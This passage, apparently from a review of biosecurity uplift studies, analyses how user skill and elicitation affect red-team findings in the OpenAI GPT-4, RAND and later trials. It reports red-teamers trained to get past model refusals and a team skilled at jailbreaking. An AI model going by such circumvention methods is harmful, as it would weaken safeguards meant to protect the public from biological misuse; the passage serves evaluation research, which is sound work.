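OpenAI checked whether participants with more prior experience of language models did better. It found no effect, but cautioned that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. If 3 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 were daily users, for example, those three would have needed to outscore the other 22 by about 1.3 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. That would put the average daily user ahead of roughly 90% of the rest. A smaller but still important benefit from practice would have gone unnoticed. Including the students would make the groups larger, but the daily users would then be mostly students, who knew less biology.

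The participants were also trained before they started, so they weren't complete beginners. The training covered asking the model to show its work step by step, asking for evidence, telling it to admit uncertainty, recognising invented facts and getting past common refusals. Participants had time to practise and could put questions to staff from OpenAI or Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI doesn't say how long this preparation lasted. The sessions themselves could last up to five hours, but half of the biologists finished within about three.

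OpenAI argued that the research version of GPT-4 made up for the biologists' inexperience with language models, because they didn't need to know how to get past refusals. This addresses only one part of elicitation, since a model that never refuses still gives poor answers to someone who leaves out context or accepts its first attempt. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons. Participants didn't have to use the model, and some who had access never sent it a message. OpenAI acknowledged that this might have led its results to understate the model, but pointed out that a real attacker could make the same mistake.

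### The argument over significance

Public criticism of the study focused on its statistical correction. OpenAI called the gains "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by luck. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow for 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

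In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the footnote "extremely dubious" and thought a gain of 0.88 points large enough to worry about. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin*, described the correction as the core objection to the study but warned against treating its findings as conclusive in either direction.

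The critics' argument is stronger. A strict correction suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, but the study's main question was obviously whether access to GPT-4 made people more accurate. The correction also reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm. Still, choosing total accuracy as the main measure after seeing the results risks bias. A larger study with a main measure chosen in advance would have avoided the problem.

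The dispute matters less than it seems to whether experts understated GPT-4, because the 0.88 points measure how much better people did with the model than without it. That gain could come from a weak model used well or a strong model used badly. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed a third group, in which either elicitation specialists used GPT-4 on the same tasks or the model answered alone. It had no such group, although later controlled trials have compared users with models working alone.

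The grading may also have hidden differences between skilled and unskilled users. Walsh points out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who got excellent answers from GPT-4 on most of a task could therefore score about the same as someone who got almost nothing from it. A RAND exercise from the same period is more directly relevant because its researchers added a team with extensive experience of language models.

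### Testers since 2025

More recent accounts by biosecurity testers are weaker evidence of inexperience. In June 2025, OpenAI remarked on biology experts' lack of practice at getting past safeguards, but a scientist who can't do that may still be very good at getting a model that doesn't refuse to explain an experiment.

In April 2026, SecureBio's three experts found GPT-5.5's scientific reasoning strong in 22 hours of conversation with it. Their situation was very different from the GPT-4 red team's, because SecureBio tests models regularly and their colleagues ran automated evaluations alongside them. Their finding shows that scientists can recognise a capable model when they have this kind of support. To learn how much the support contributed, SecureBio would have had to give the same model and the same 22 hours to equally qualified biologists who had barely used a language model before.

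## What did RAND find when it varied who was on the team?

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, was published in January 2024 by RAND, a US policy research organisation. It found that access to language models from summer 2023 made no detectable difference to how well teams planned a biological attack on paper. Of three teams with unusual mixes of skills, one got the highest score and the other two got two of the three lowest. The top-scoring team was skilled with language models but had no background in biology, which makes the contrast relevant to pairing.

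### Twelve mixed teams

The 45 participants formed 15 teams of three. RAND supplied 27 of the researchers, and the other 18 came from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also graded OpenAI's GPT-4 study. Twelve of the teams were "red cells", and RAND suggested that each of these have one strategist, at least one member with biology experience and one with language-model experience. A red cell that followed this suggestion would have been close to a paired team, but RAND doesn't say how closely each one did. Some members knew little about past biological attacks.

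The red cells worked on four vignettes, short scenarios that set out an attacker's aims and resources. For each vignette, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had one of two models, which RAND identified only as LLM A and LLM B. RAND assigned the red cells at random. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Every cell, even those without a model, received a two-page introduction to AI assistants that covered prompting and ways around refusals.

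Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and submit final scores. RAND combined the scores for the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

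The red cells' viability scores were as follows.

| Vignette | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the eight red cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time even if the models made no difference. No plan scored near 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

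Twelve cells are too few to rule out a useful amount of help. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. RAND acknowledged that it could detect only differences of around 1.0 and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. The spread of the scores suggests it would take about sixteen times as many.

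The models also kept their safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one cell using it reported that it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users lost time checking its claims, and one cell sometimes had to ask four or five times before it got an answer. The exercise therefore tested the models' capabilities and safeguards together. RAND did not try models without safeguards or models fine-tuned for the task, so its result describes how much help these teams got from safeguarded models and doesn't establish the most that the models could do.

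A cell's opinion of its model was a poor guide to the cell's score. The LLM B cell on vignette 1 was generally pleased with the model and said it had got the information it needed, but the cell received the lowest score of any red cell.

### The crimson and black cells

RAND added three more cells, which all worked on vignette 3 with access to a model. The two "crimson" cells had relevant operational experience but little experience with biology or language models. The "black" cell was in effect a team of elicitation specialists without a scientist. It was highly experienced with language models, including ways of getting past their refusals, but lacked biological and operational experience. RAND brought it in partway through the exercise, after noticing that the red cells were struggling to get useful help.

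| Cell on vignette 3 | Access | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| Red | LLM A and internet | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Red | LLM B and internet | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | LLM A and internet | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Crimson | LLM B and internet | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black | LLM B and internet | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

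The black cell had the highest viability score of the 15 cells. It also had the highest score for operations and tied for second on biology, although it had no background in either. With the same model, it scored 2.00 points more than the red cell, which scored 1.99 more than the crimson cell.

The crimson results are less clear than RAND's summary suggests. RAND wrote that the two crimson cells did considerably worse than the red cells, but the one with LLM A finished only 0.25 points behind the red cell with the same model. The large gap comes from the other crimson cell. RAND published scores of 3.00 and 1.25 for it, with a geometric mean of 1.25, but the geometric mean of those scores is 1.94, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The cell ranks last of the 15 either way.

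RAND had no comparable team working without a model for either crimson cell. The cells may have done badly despite some help from the model, or the model may have misled them. RAND acknowledged that it couldn't tell how much worse they would have done without it.

The black cell's score needs a separate correction because the cell started and finished later than the others, so only four experts assessed its plan and they did not formally discuss it. Scores for the other plans fell by an average of more than 0.50 points after formal discussion. The same reduction would leave the black cell at about 4.74, which is below the best red cell's 5.11 on vignette 2, but it would still rank first on vignette 3 by more than a point. Its score would have had to fall by 1.67 points after discussion to match that of the red cell that had only the internet.

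A drop of 0.50 may be too small a correction, because a plan that gets an exceptionally high score from a few assessors is more likely than an average plan to have had generous ones. A full review would probably have lowered its score by more. However, RAND reports that its experts mostly agreed from the start and that discussion changed their scores only modestly. The black cell probably did well, but its exact lead is uncertain.

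### Why the black cell did well

After reviewing the chat logs and consulting the cell's members, RAND concluded that skill at getting past the language model's refusals had not affected the result. It attributed the biology score mainly to "diligent reading and adept interpretation" of published research. The cell also did not rely on the model for the central tactics of its plan.

If RAND is right, the black cell's success doesn't show that the red cells under-elicited LLM B. It also doesn't show that elicitation specialists can test a model without biologists, because the cell was asked to write a good plan, not to judge whether the model's answers were correct. Its members also had up to 80 hours each to read, so they may have known a fair amount of the relevant biology by the end.

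RAND's explanation isn't conclusive. A model can help someone navigate unfamiliar papers without supplying anything they later copy into a plan, and people don't always remember where an idea came from. A second black cell with only internet access would have been a better check, but RAND didn't have one. If that cell had also scored around 5, the members' research skills would have been the likely cause, while a score around 3 would have suggested that the model made the difference.

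RAND concluded more broadly that, compared with access to a model, "a greater source of variability appears to be red team composition". It treated this mostly as a nuisance, and wanted future exercises to have more cells and more standardised skills so that differences between teams would not obscure the model's effect.

Walsh took the finding further, calling it a valuable insight that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a language model. He wrote that the black cell scored almost double the corresponding red teams. That is true of the two vignette 3 red cells that had a model, which averaged 2.81, but the black cell scored only about 1.6 times as much as the red cell with the same model. Walsh also said the literature that the cell read so well was about language models, when RAND was referring to biology papers. His version makes the black cell's success sound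 more like a product of its AI expertise.

RAND's conclusion also rests on an uneven comparison. The 0.22-point difference is between averages over several cells, which reduces the effect of luck, whereas the gaps involving the black and crimson cells are between single teams. Single red cells with a model differed from the internet-only cell on the same vignette by as much as 1.23 points in either direction. The black cell led the red cell with the same model by 2.00 points, which is about nine times 0.22 but less than twice 1.23. The 0.50-point correction reduces that lead to about 1.50.

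Readers of Lizka's *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggested other explanations in the comments. Jeff Kaufman thought people who are good at getting around a model's refusals might also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm. If so, the cell's skill with models would be a sign of another talent and not the cause of its score. Alternatively, Kaufman suggested, the result could just be chance in who was assigned to which cell. Lizka considered a single team close to an anecdote, but was reminded of research on superforecasters, people who make unusually accurate predictions, often outside their own field.

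There is a serious possibility that the black cell's high score was noise. The eight red cells with a model averaged 3.30, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. The black cell's corrected score of 4.74 is about 1.4 standard deviations above that average, which would not be very surprising for one team among 15. This rough calculation probably understates how well the black cell did, because it pools all four vignettes and RAND's experts considered the biology in vignette 3 relatively difficult.

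Effort may also have varied. RAND reports that members of the red cells had different deadlines and levels of commitment, and that some cells settled for less ambitious aims than others. One internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its vignette. RAND recruited the black cell for a side study, so its members may have been more motivated, though RAND doesn't suggest this.

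The red cells are a more direct test of mixed teams than the black cell, and they showed no uplift. RAND had no conventional comparison, such as a cell of three biologists with the same model, so this result doesn't show that mixing skills is useless. The models of summer 2023 may have been unable to help much, or their safeguards may have blocked the help they could have given. Within a cell, the person with language-model experience and the biologist may also have worked on different questions. RAND noted that most cells ended up dividing the work between themselves and the model instead of using the model continuously, but it didn't report how the members divided the work among themselves.

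### Later work

RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) left out the comparison of teams. It described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", a stronger claim than twelve cells could support. Mouton and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the full report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

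The evidence from this period was also less independent than you would expect from the number of studies. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four early studies of whether language models could help people plan biological attacks and found that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of them. In RAND's exercise, Gryphon provided 18 of the participants and two of the eight expert assessors, and another two assessors were RAND's own researchers.

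Later RAND studies found more cause for concern in newer models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, talked with three models from 2024 and concluded that they could already guide motivated users. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), including Guest from the original exercise, found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. Neither result contradicts the 2023 exercise, because the models and tasks were different.

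In a much larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to work with or without a pre-release model and tried to give each group a similar mix of prior experience with language models. They found no material uplift in biology. Balancing the groups makes it less likely that a few skilled users will distort the comparison, but measuring how much skill matters would require comparing experienced and inexperienced users within each group.

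## How much of a model's ability do human users leave unused?

Researchers can also learn how much a user's skill matters by comparing people using a model with the model working alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study of dangerous uplift include three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the model on its own, and people with the model. If the model does better on its own than people do with it, those people are leaving some of its ability unused.

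Vaccaro and colleagues express both comparisons as ratios. The uplift ratio divides the score of people with the model by the score of people without it. The synergy ratio divides the score of people with the model by the higher of two scores, that of people alone and that of the model alone. Suppose people score 10% without the model and 30% with it, while the model alone scores 60%. The uplift ratio is then 3 and the synergy ratio is 0.5. A study that didn't test the model alone would report a threefold uplift but wouldn't show that a more skilful user might have doubled that uplift.

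Describing the model as working "alone" is slightly misleading, because researchers still write the prompt, choose the tools and decide how many attempts to allow. In effect, the comparison is between two sets of users, the participants and the researchers. If the researchers elicit the model weakly, its solo score will understate its ability, and the participants will seem to leave less of that ability unused than they do.

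Users can leave some of a model's ability unused by asking questions poorly and by misjudging the answers. Suppose a model would answer half of a set of questions correctly if asked well. A user whose prompts draw out 80% of those correct answers, and who accepts 70% of the correct answers they see, gets 28% of the questions right with the model's help (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7).

### Novices on computer-based tasks

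Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran all three conditions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and film answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer coding or design task, either with or without models. Those with models could switch between several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

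Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without model access. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the uplift was clearly large.

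On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists using only the internet scored 22.2%, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison favors the novices. Zhang and colleagues did not test experts using models, who would have been the most relevant group for judging how well scientists elicit a model's abilities.

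The table compares novices using models with models working alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored about half as high as a model working alone. On LAB-Bench, they scored about 70% as high. Both solo scores appear to come from the best single model, which participants could not have identified in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used most, handled only a third of their messages. Some of the gap may therefore come from choosing a weaker model rather than using a model badly.

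But the gap could also be an underestimate, because the researchers prompted the models without worked examples (zero-shot) on these question sets.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam are only weak evidence that people add something of their own, or that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 27.8% may mean just five right answers, about one more than the best model's rate would give. Some participants also found exam questions posted in full online.

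On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53%, novices without them scored 58%, and models alone averaged less than either group. But two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. The researchers also gave the human participants, but not the models, the published paper behind the task. The models' low average when working alone therefore doesn't show that the novices got the most out of them.

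### Why the novices fell short

About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That makes sense for people who can't judge the answers, because when a model is more accurate than they are, overruling it is more likely to discard a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Deferring to the models would be a poor rule for a red team, which has to find out when a confidently stated answer is wrong.

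These descriptions of behaviour are rough. A language model labelled the participants' written comments, and it applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the participants in the internet-only condition, who weren't supposed to have a model that could refuse. The study's claim that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards is also weak, because it counts everyone who gave no sign of difficulty, including people who may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

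Motivation could also explain some of the gap. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for right answers. A determined attacker, or a red teamer whose job is to find the model's limits, might keep going longer. Scores with models improved over time on most tests, so a user who stopped early would probably have left more of the model's ability unused.

Some participants had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with the rest. That comparison would have directly tested whether practice narrows the gap, though with so few people the result would probably have been inconclusive.

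### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger randomised trial with real laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Half of the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

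The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

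Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that someone with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models might therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase for users like these is very unlikely.

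The result on the main measure is much less informative. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial can't show directly how much ability the participants left unused, because it had no model-alone condition, since a chatbot can't do physical lab work. The usage data give some indirect evidence. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues report that 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine would often show a problem more clearly than a novice could describe it. The true share may be lower than 40%, because the researchers couldn't count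 images sent to Claude.

People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as a hint that using a model well may require more prompting skill than the participants had. It could equally mean the models had little more to offer. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. The interval for the effect of heavier use was wide enough to include a large benefit.

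The trial offers little direct evidence that experience helps. Among participants with access to models, those who reported more experience with them were slightly less likely to succeed at growing cells, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. All participants had also received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. This made them more alike, but the trial can't show what the training added. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying users' training and familiarity with the model where possible.

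Other failures probably had more to do with the models. For the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones. A biologist might have caught the errors, and an elicitation specialist might have given the model software for checking sequences. The novices had neither kind of expertise, and the trial doesn't show which they needed more.

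*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it.

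The researchers offered help to anyone who got stuck, which could include help writing another prompt. This makes it hard to measure what users could have got from the model by themselves, because an expert may have fixed some of their weakest prompts. The study doesn't report how often this happened or whether it changed any result. If it had reported both, the help would have been a small test of pairing.

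Romero-Severson and colleagues also saw problems that better prompting might not have solved. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but users complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work, though an experienced user would probably have asked for a shorter answer.

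### Physicians using GPT-4

Novices may leave some of a model's ability unused because they don't understand the subject. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested people with medical training, randomly assigning 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4.

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The uplift ratio, which compares physicians' scores with and without GPT-4, was about 1.03. The synergy ratio, which compares their score with GPT-4 to GPT-4's own score, was about 0.83.

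Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have prompted GPT-4 ineffectively, become attached to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. The remedy would depend on the cause, since training in prompting wouldn't help a physician who had already seen the correct diagnosis and rejected it.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 successor, started from the possibility that physicians lacked skill at prompting. It used another randomised trial to test a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. This approach changes the tool instead of training its users, so a positive result would show that a better interface can make up for some missing skill, but not how much physicians would gain by learning to use an ordinary model.

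Physicians do sometimes benefit from using a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, often with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources. The participants had similar medical backgrounds to those in the diagnosis trial, and both trials used GPT-4, so the task may affect how much professionals gain. A physician who already has a diagnosis in mind may ignore a different one from the model but welcome a list of further things to consider.

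### What carries over to biosecurity scientists

The results for novices probably exaggerate how much of a model's ability a biologist would leave unused. A biologist can use scientific knowledge to elicit better answers by noticing a wrong sequence, asking about it in technical language and recognising a good answer. Hong and colleagues point out that many biology benchmarks consist of questions written by experts, so a model's high score already depends on questions a novice may not know how to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that uplift may depend on what the user already knows.

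The diagnosis trial is a closer comparison, because its participants were professionals working in their own field. It shows that knowing a subject doesn't guarantee that someone will use a model's full ability. The possibility that experts reject correct answers is especially relevant to red teams, because a biologist who does so may wrongly record that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

But a red teamer's job differs from that of the physicians in the study. Goh and colleagues scored the physicians on their own reasoning, and the physicians were free to ignore GPT-4. A red teamer is supposed to find out what the model can do and would normally record its answer even after disagreeing with it, so another reader can check whether the red teamer was right to disagree.

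The physicians also worked quickly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article, reports that they had an hour for up to six cases and that those with GPT-4 spent an average of 519 seconds (just under nine minutes) on each. SecureBio's experts had about 22 hours with GPT-5.5, enough time to rephrase questions and follow up on surprising answers. The written cases were also easier to give a model in full than many biology problems, which may depend on equipment, images or facts that the scientist forgets to mention. More time should reduce the share of a model's ability that goes unused and missing context should increase it, but none of these trials measured the net effect for biosecurity scientists.

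No one could therefore correct a red team's findings by applying the 16-point gap between GPT-4's median score and that of the physicians who used it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may depend less on their users.

### What a null result can mean

When people with a model do no better than people without it, they may have used the model badly, the model may have given poor advice even when used well, or the obstacle may have been physical. A novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate a cell culture. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

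Three factors could have affected Hong and colleagues' main result. Many participants apparently never sent the models a photograph, and the models gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hands-on technique is easier to learn by watching. Comparing the two original groups can't separate these explanations, because each predicts roughly the same result.

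The most useful addition would be a group of novices who do the laboratory work themselves while an elicitation specialist with no biology training operates the model for them. If they did much better than novices using the model on their own, weak use of the model would be the likely cause. If they did no better, a further group could get advice from an experienced biologist through the same kind of chat window. The table shows the results each explanation predicts, assuming only one applies.

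| Main obstacle | Novice uses the model | Specialist uses the model for the novice | Biologist advises the novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak use | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Weak model | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |
| Physical skill | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |

The obstacles would overlap, so the gains would probably be partial. The specialist might also help simply by being good at research, which is how RAND explained much of its black cell's success. To rule this out, the trial would need another group whose specialist could use only the internet.

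If about 6% of novices normally complete the core tasks, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Hong and colleagues had about 77 per group. A trial that used a shorter task or measured partial progress would need fewer people, and would still show whether a specialist can get help from the model that the novice couldn't.

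## What goes wrong when elicitation specialists work without scientists?

An elicitation specialist working without a scientist will usually make a model look more capable than it is, by accepting fluent answers that are wrong, incomplete or already in a textbook. But they may also discard the model's best answer.

### Convincing but wrong answers

In Anthropic's study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful output from the company's models, which were far weaker than today's, and rated their own success. Judging some attempts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, required knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and the researchers didn't know whether the crowdworkers had it. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations, or letting crowdworkers flag attacks that needed an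 expert to judge them. They had also asked participants how actionable the answers were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings.

Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations again. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32 when the original attacker's rating was included. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) The highest kappa was 0.55, when only the reviewers' ratings were counted and they chose between just success and failure. But most of the attacks concerned topics like hate speech and discrimination, so these figures are weak evidence of how badly untrained people judge chemistry. The personal data that some crowdworkers extracted is a closer parallel. When the researchers checked it, some of the addresses appeared to be invented, and other details, such as social security numbers, were difficult to verify.

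Models have become more fluent since then, which makes their wrong answers harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on a Polish legal qualifying exam, in which GPT-4.1 failed the written judgment with 37 points out of 100. The examiners remarked that its work could still look professionally drafted to a non-expert.

A reader who is right most of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 out of 100 answers would work, and a reader who doesn't know the science accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. That reader flags 23 answers, of which only 4 would work. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each extra wrong answer is another one the reader might accept.

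### Five answers to a laboratory question

Suppose a student uses PCR, a routine method for copying DNA, on a leaf sample and gets a band of the expected size on the gel. The control tube, which contained water instead of leaf DNA, gives the same band. An elicitation specialist asks a model what went wrong and collects five well-written answers. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for each answer from a non-biologist and a biologist. Primers are the short pieces of DNA that start the copying.

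| Model's answer | Non-biologist | Biologist | Biologist's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The primers are sticking to each other. Redesign them (with detailed calculations). | 9 | 1 | That would give a much shorter fragment. |
| 2. The temperature is too low, so the primers bind in the wrong places. Raise it in steps. | 8 | 1 | The water should contain no DNA for them to bind to. |
| 3. Too many cycles are amplifying the background. Run fewer and subtract the control's brightness. | 7 | 2 | This hides the problem. |
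| 4. Leaf DNA has got into the reagents. Repeat with fresh ones. | 4 | 9 | This explains why both tubes give the same band. |
| 5. Too much magnesium is making the enzyme less selective. Use less. | 8 | 1 | Selectivity doesn't matter if there is nothing to copy. |

The non-biologist gives the model's answers an average score of 7.2 and the biologist gives them 2.8, so the non-biologist greatly overrates the typical answer. The non-biologist would also miss the model's best answer, choosing the first, which the biologist considers nearly worthless, over the short fourth answer that solves the problem.

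Further elicitation could make both errors worse. If the specialist adjusts the prompt to raise the non-biologist's scores, the model will probably produce more calculations and fewer plain answers like answer 4. An automated grader that also misclassified this as a selectivity problem would give answers 2 and 5 high scores, which would seem to confirm the non-biologist's scores.

### Effort spent on the wrong target

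Elicitation specialists usually need a score they can try to raise, and biology benchmarks provide one. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue that a long list of unconnected questions can misrepresent the threat. In their hypothetical example, a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions about practical know-how, but the 25% it answers correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. Someone who saw only the low score would probably find it reassuring.

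Without scientists, elicitation specialists can spend weeks getting a model to recite information that was never an obstacle to an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues point out that much information about biological weapons is already public, so repeating it provides little uplift unless the model finds it much faster than a person could. They also note that some of an attacker's difficulties are operational, not biological. They were developing their own benchmark, so they had a reason to stress the faults of existing ones, but this criticism doesn't depend on theirs being better.

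*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated statistically how well each benchmark question separates stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Deciding which tasks are relevant requires scientific judgement and can't be done from the scores alone.

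Even a high score on a relevant test may be weak evidence of practical ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that its virology and pathogen tests don't directly assess whether someone could carry out the work in a laboratory, or whether the model would improve a user's results. Its version of the Virology Capabilities Test also omitted 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, although scientists often start troubleshooting an experiment by looking at it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models didn't clearly help participants complete the core tasks, though this may be partly because participants used them poorly.

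Scaffolds can also improve an answer's appearance more than its substance. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six models a cancer-research task, with and without a package of research tools and instructions. Reviewers with some biomedical background rated Kimi K2.6 1.68 points higher on a seven-point scale when it had the package, while experts' average rating didn't change. But for GLM-5.1, the experts' rating rose by 0.50 points with the package and the other reviewers' rating fell slightly.

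These comparisons are only suggestive, because each rests on one answer without the package and two with it, and the researchers work for the company whose package they tested. Across all six models, both groups of reviewers slightly favoured the package. The average gap between the two experts' scores was larger than the package's apparent improvement to the answers, so expertise didn't guarantee a reliable score.

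### Automated graders

Many evaluators use another language model to grade answers. This is cheap, but it doesn't necessarily supply the missing scientific knowledge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that how well a model performs a task may affect how validly it can judge that task. If the grader was trained on much the same text as the tested model, it may also make some of the same errors.

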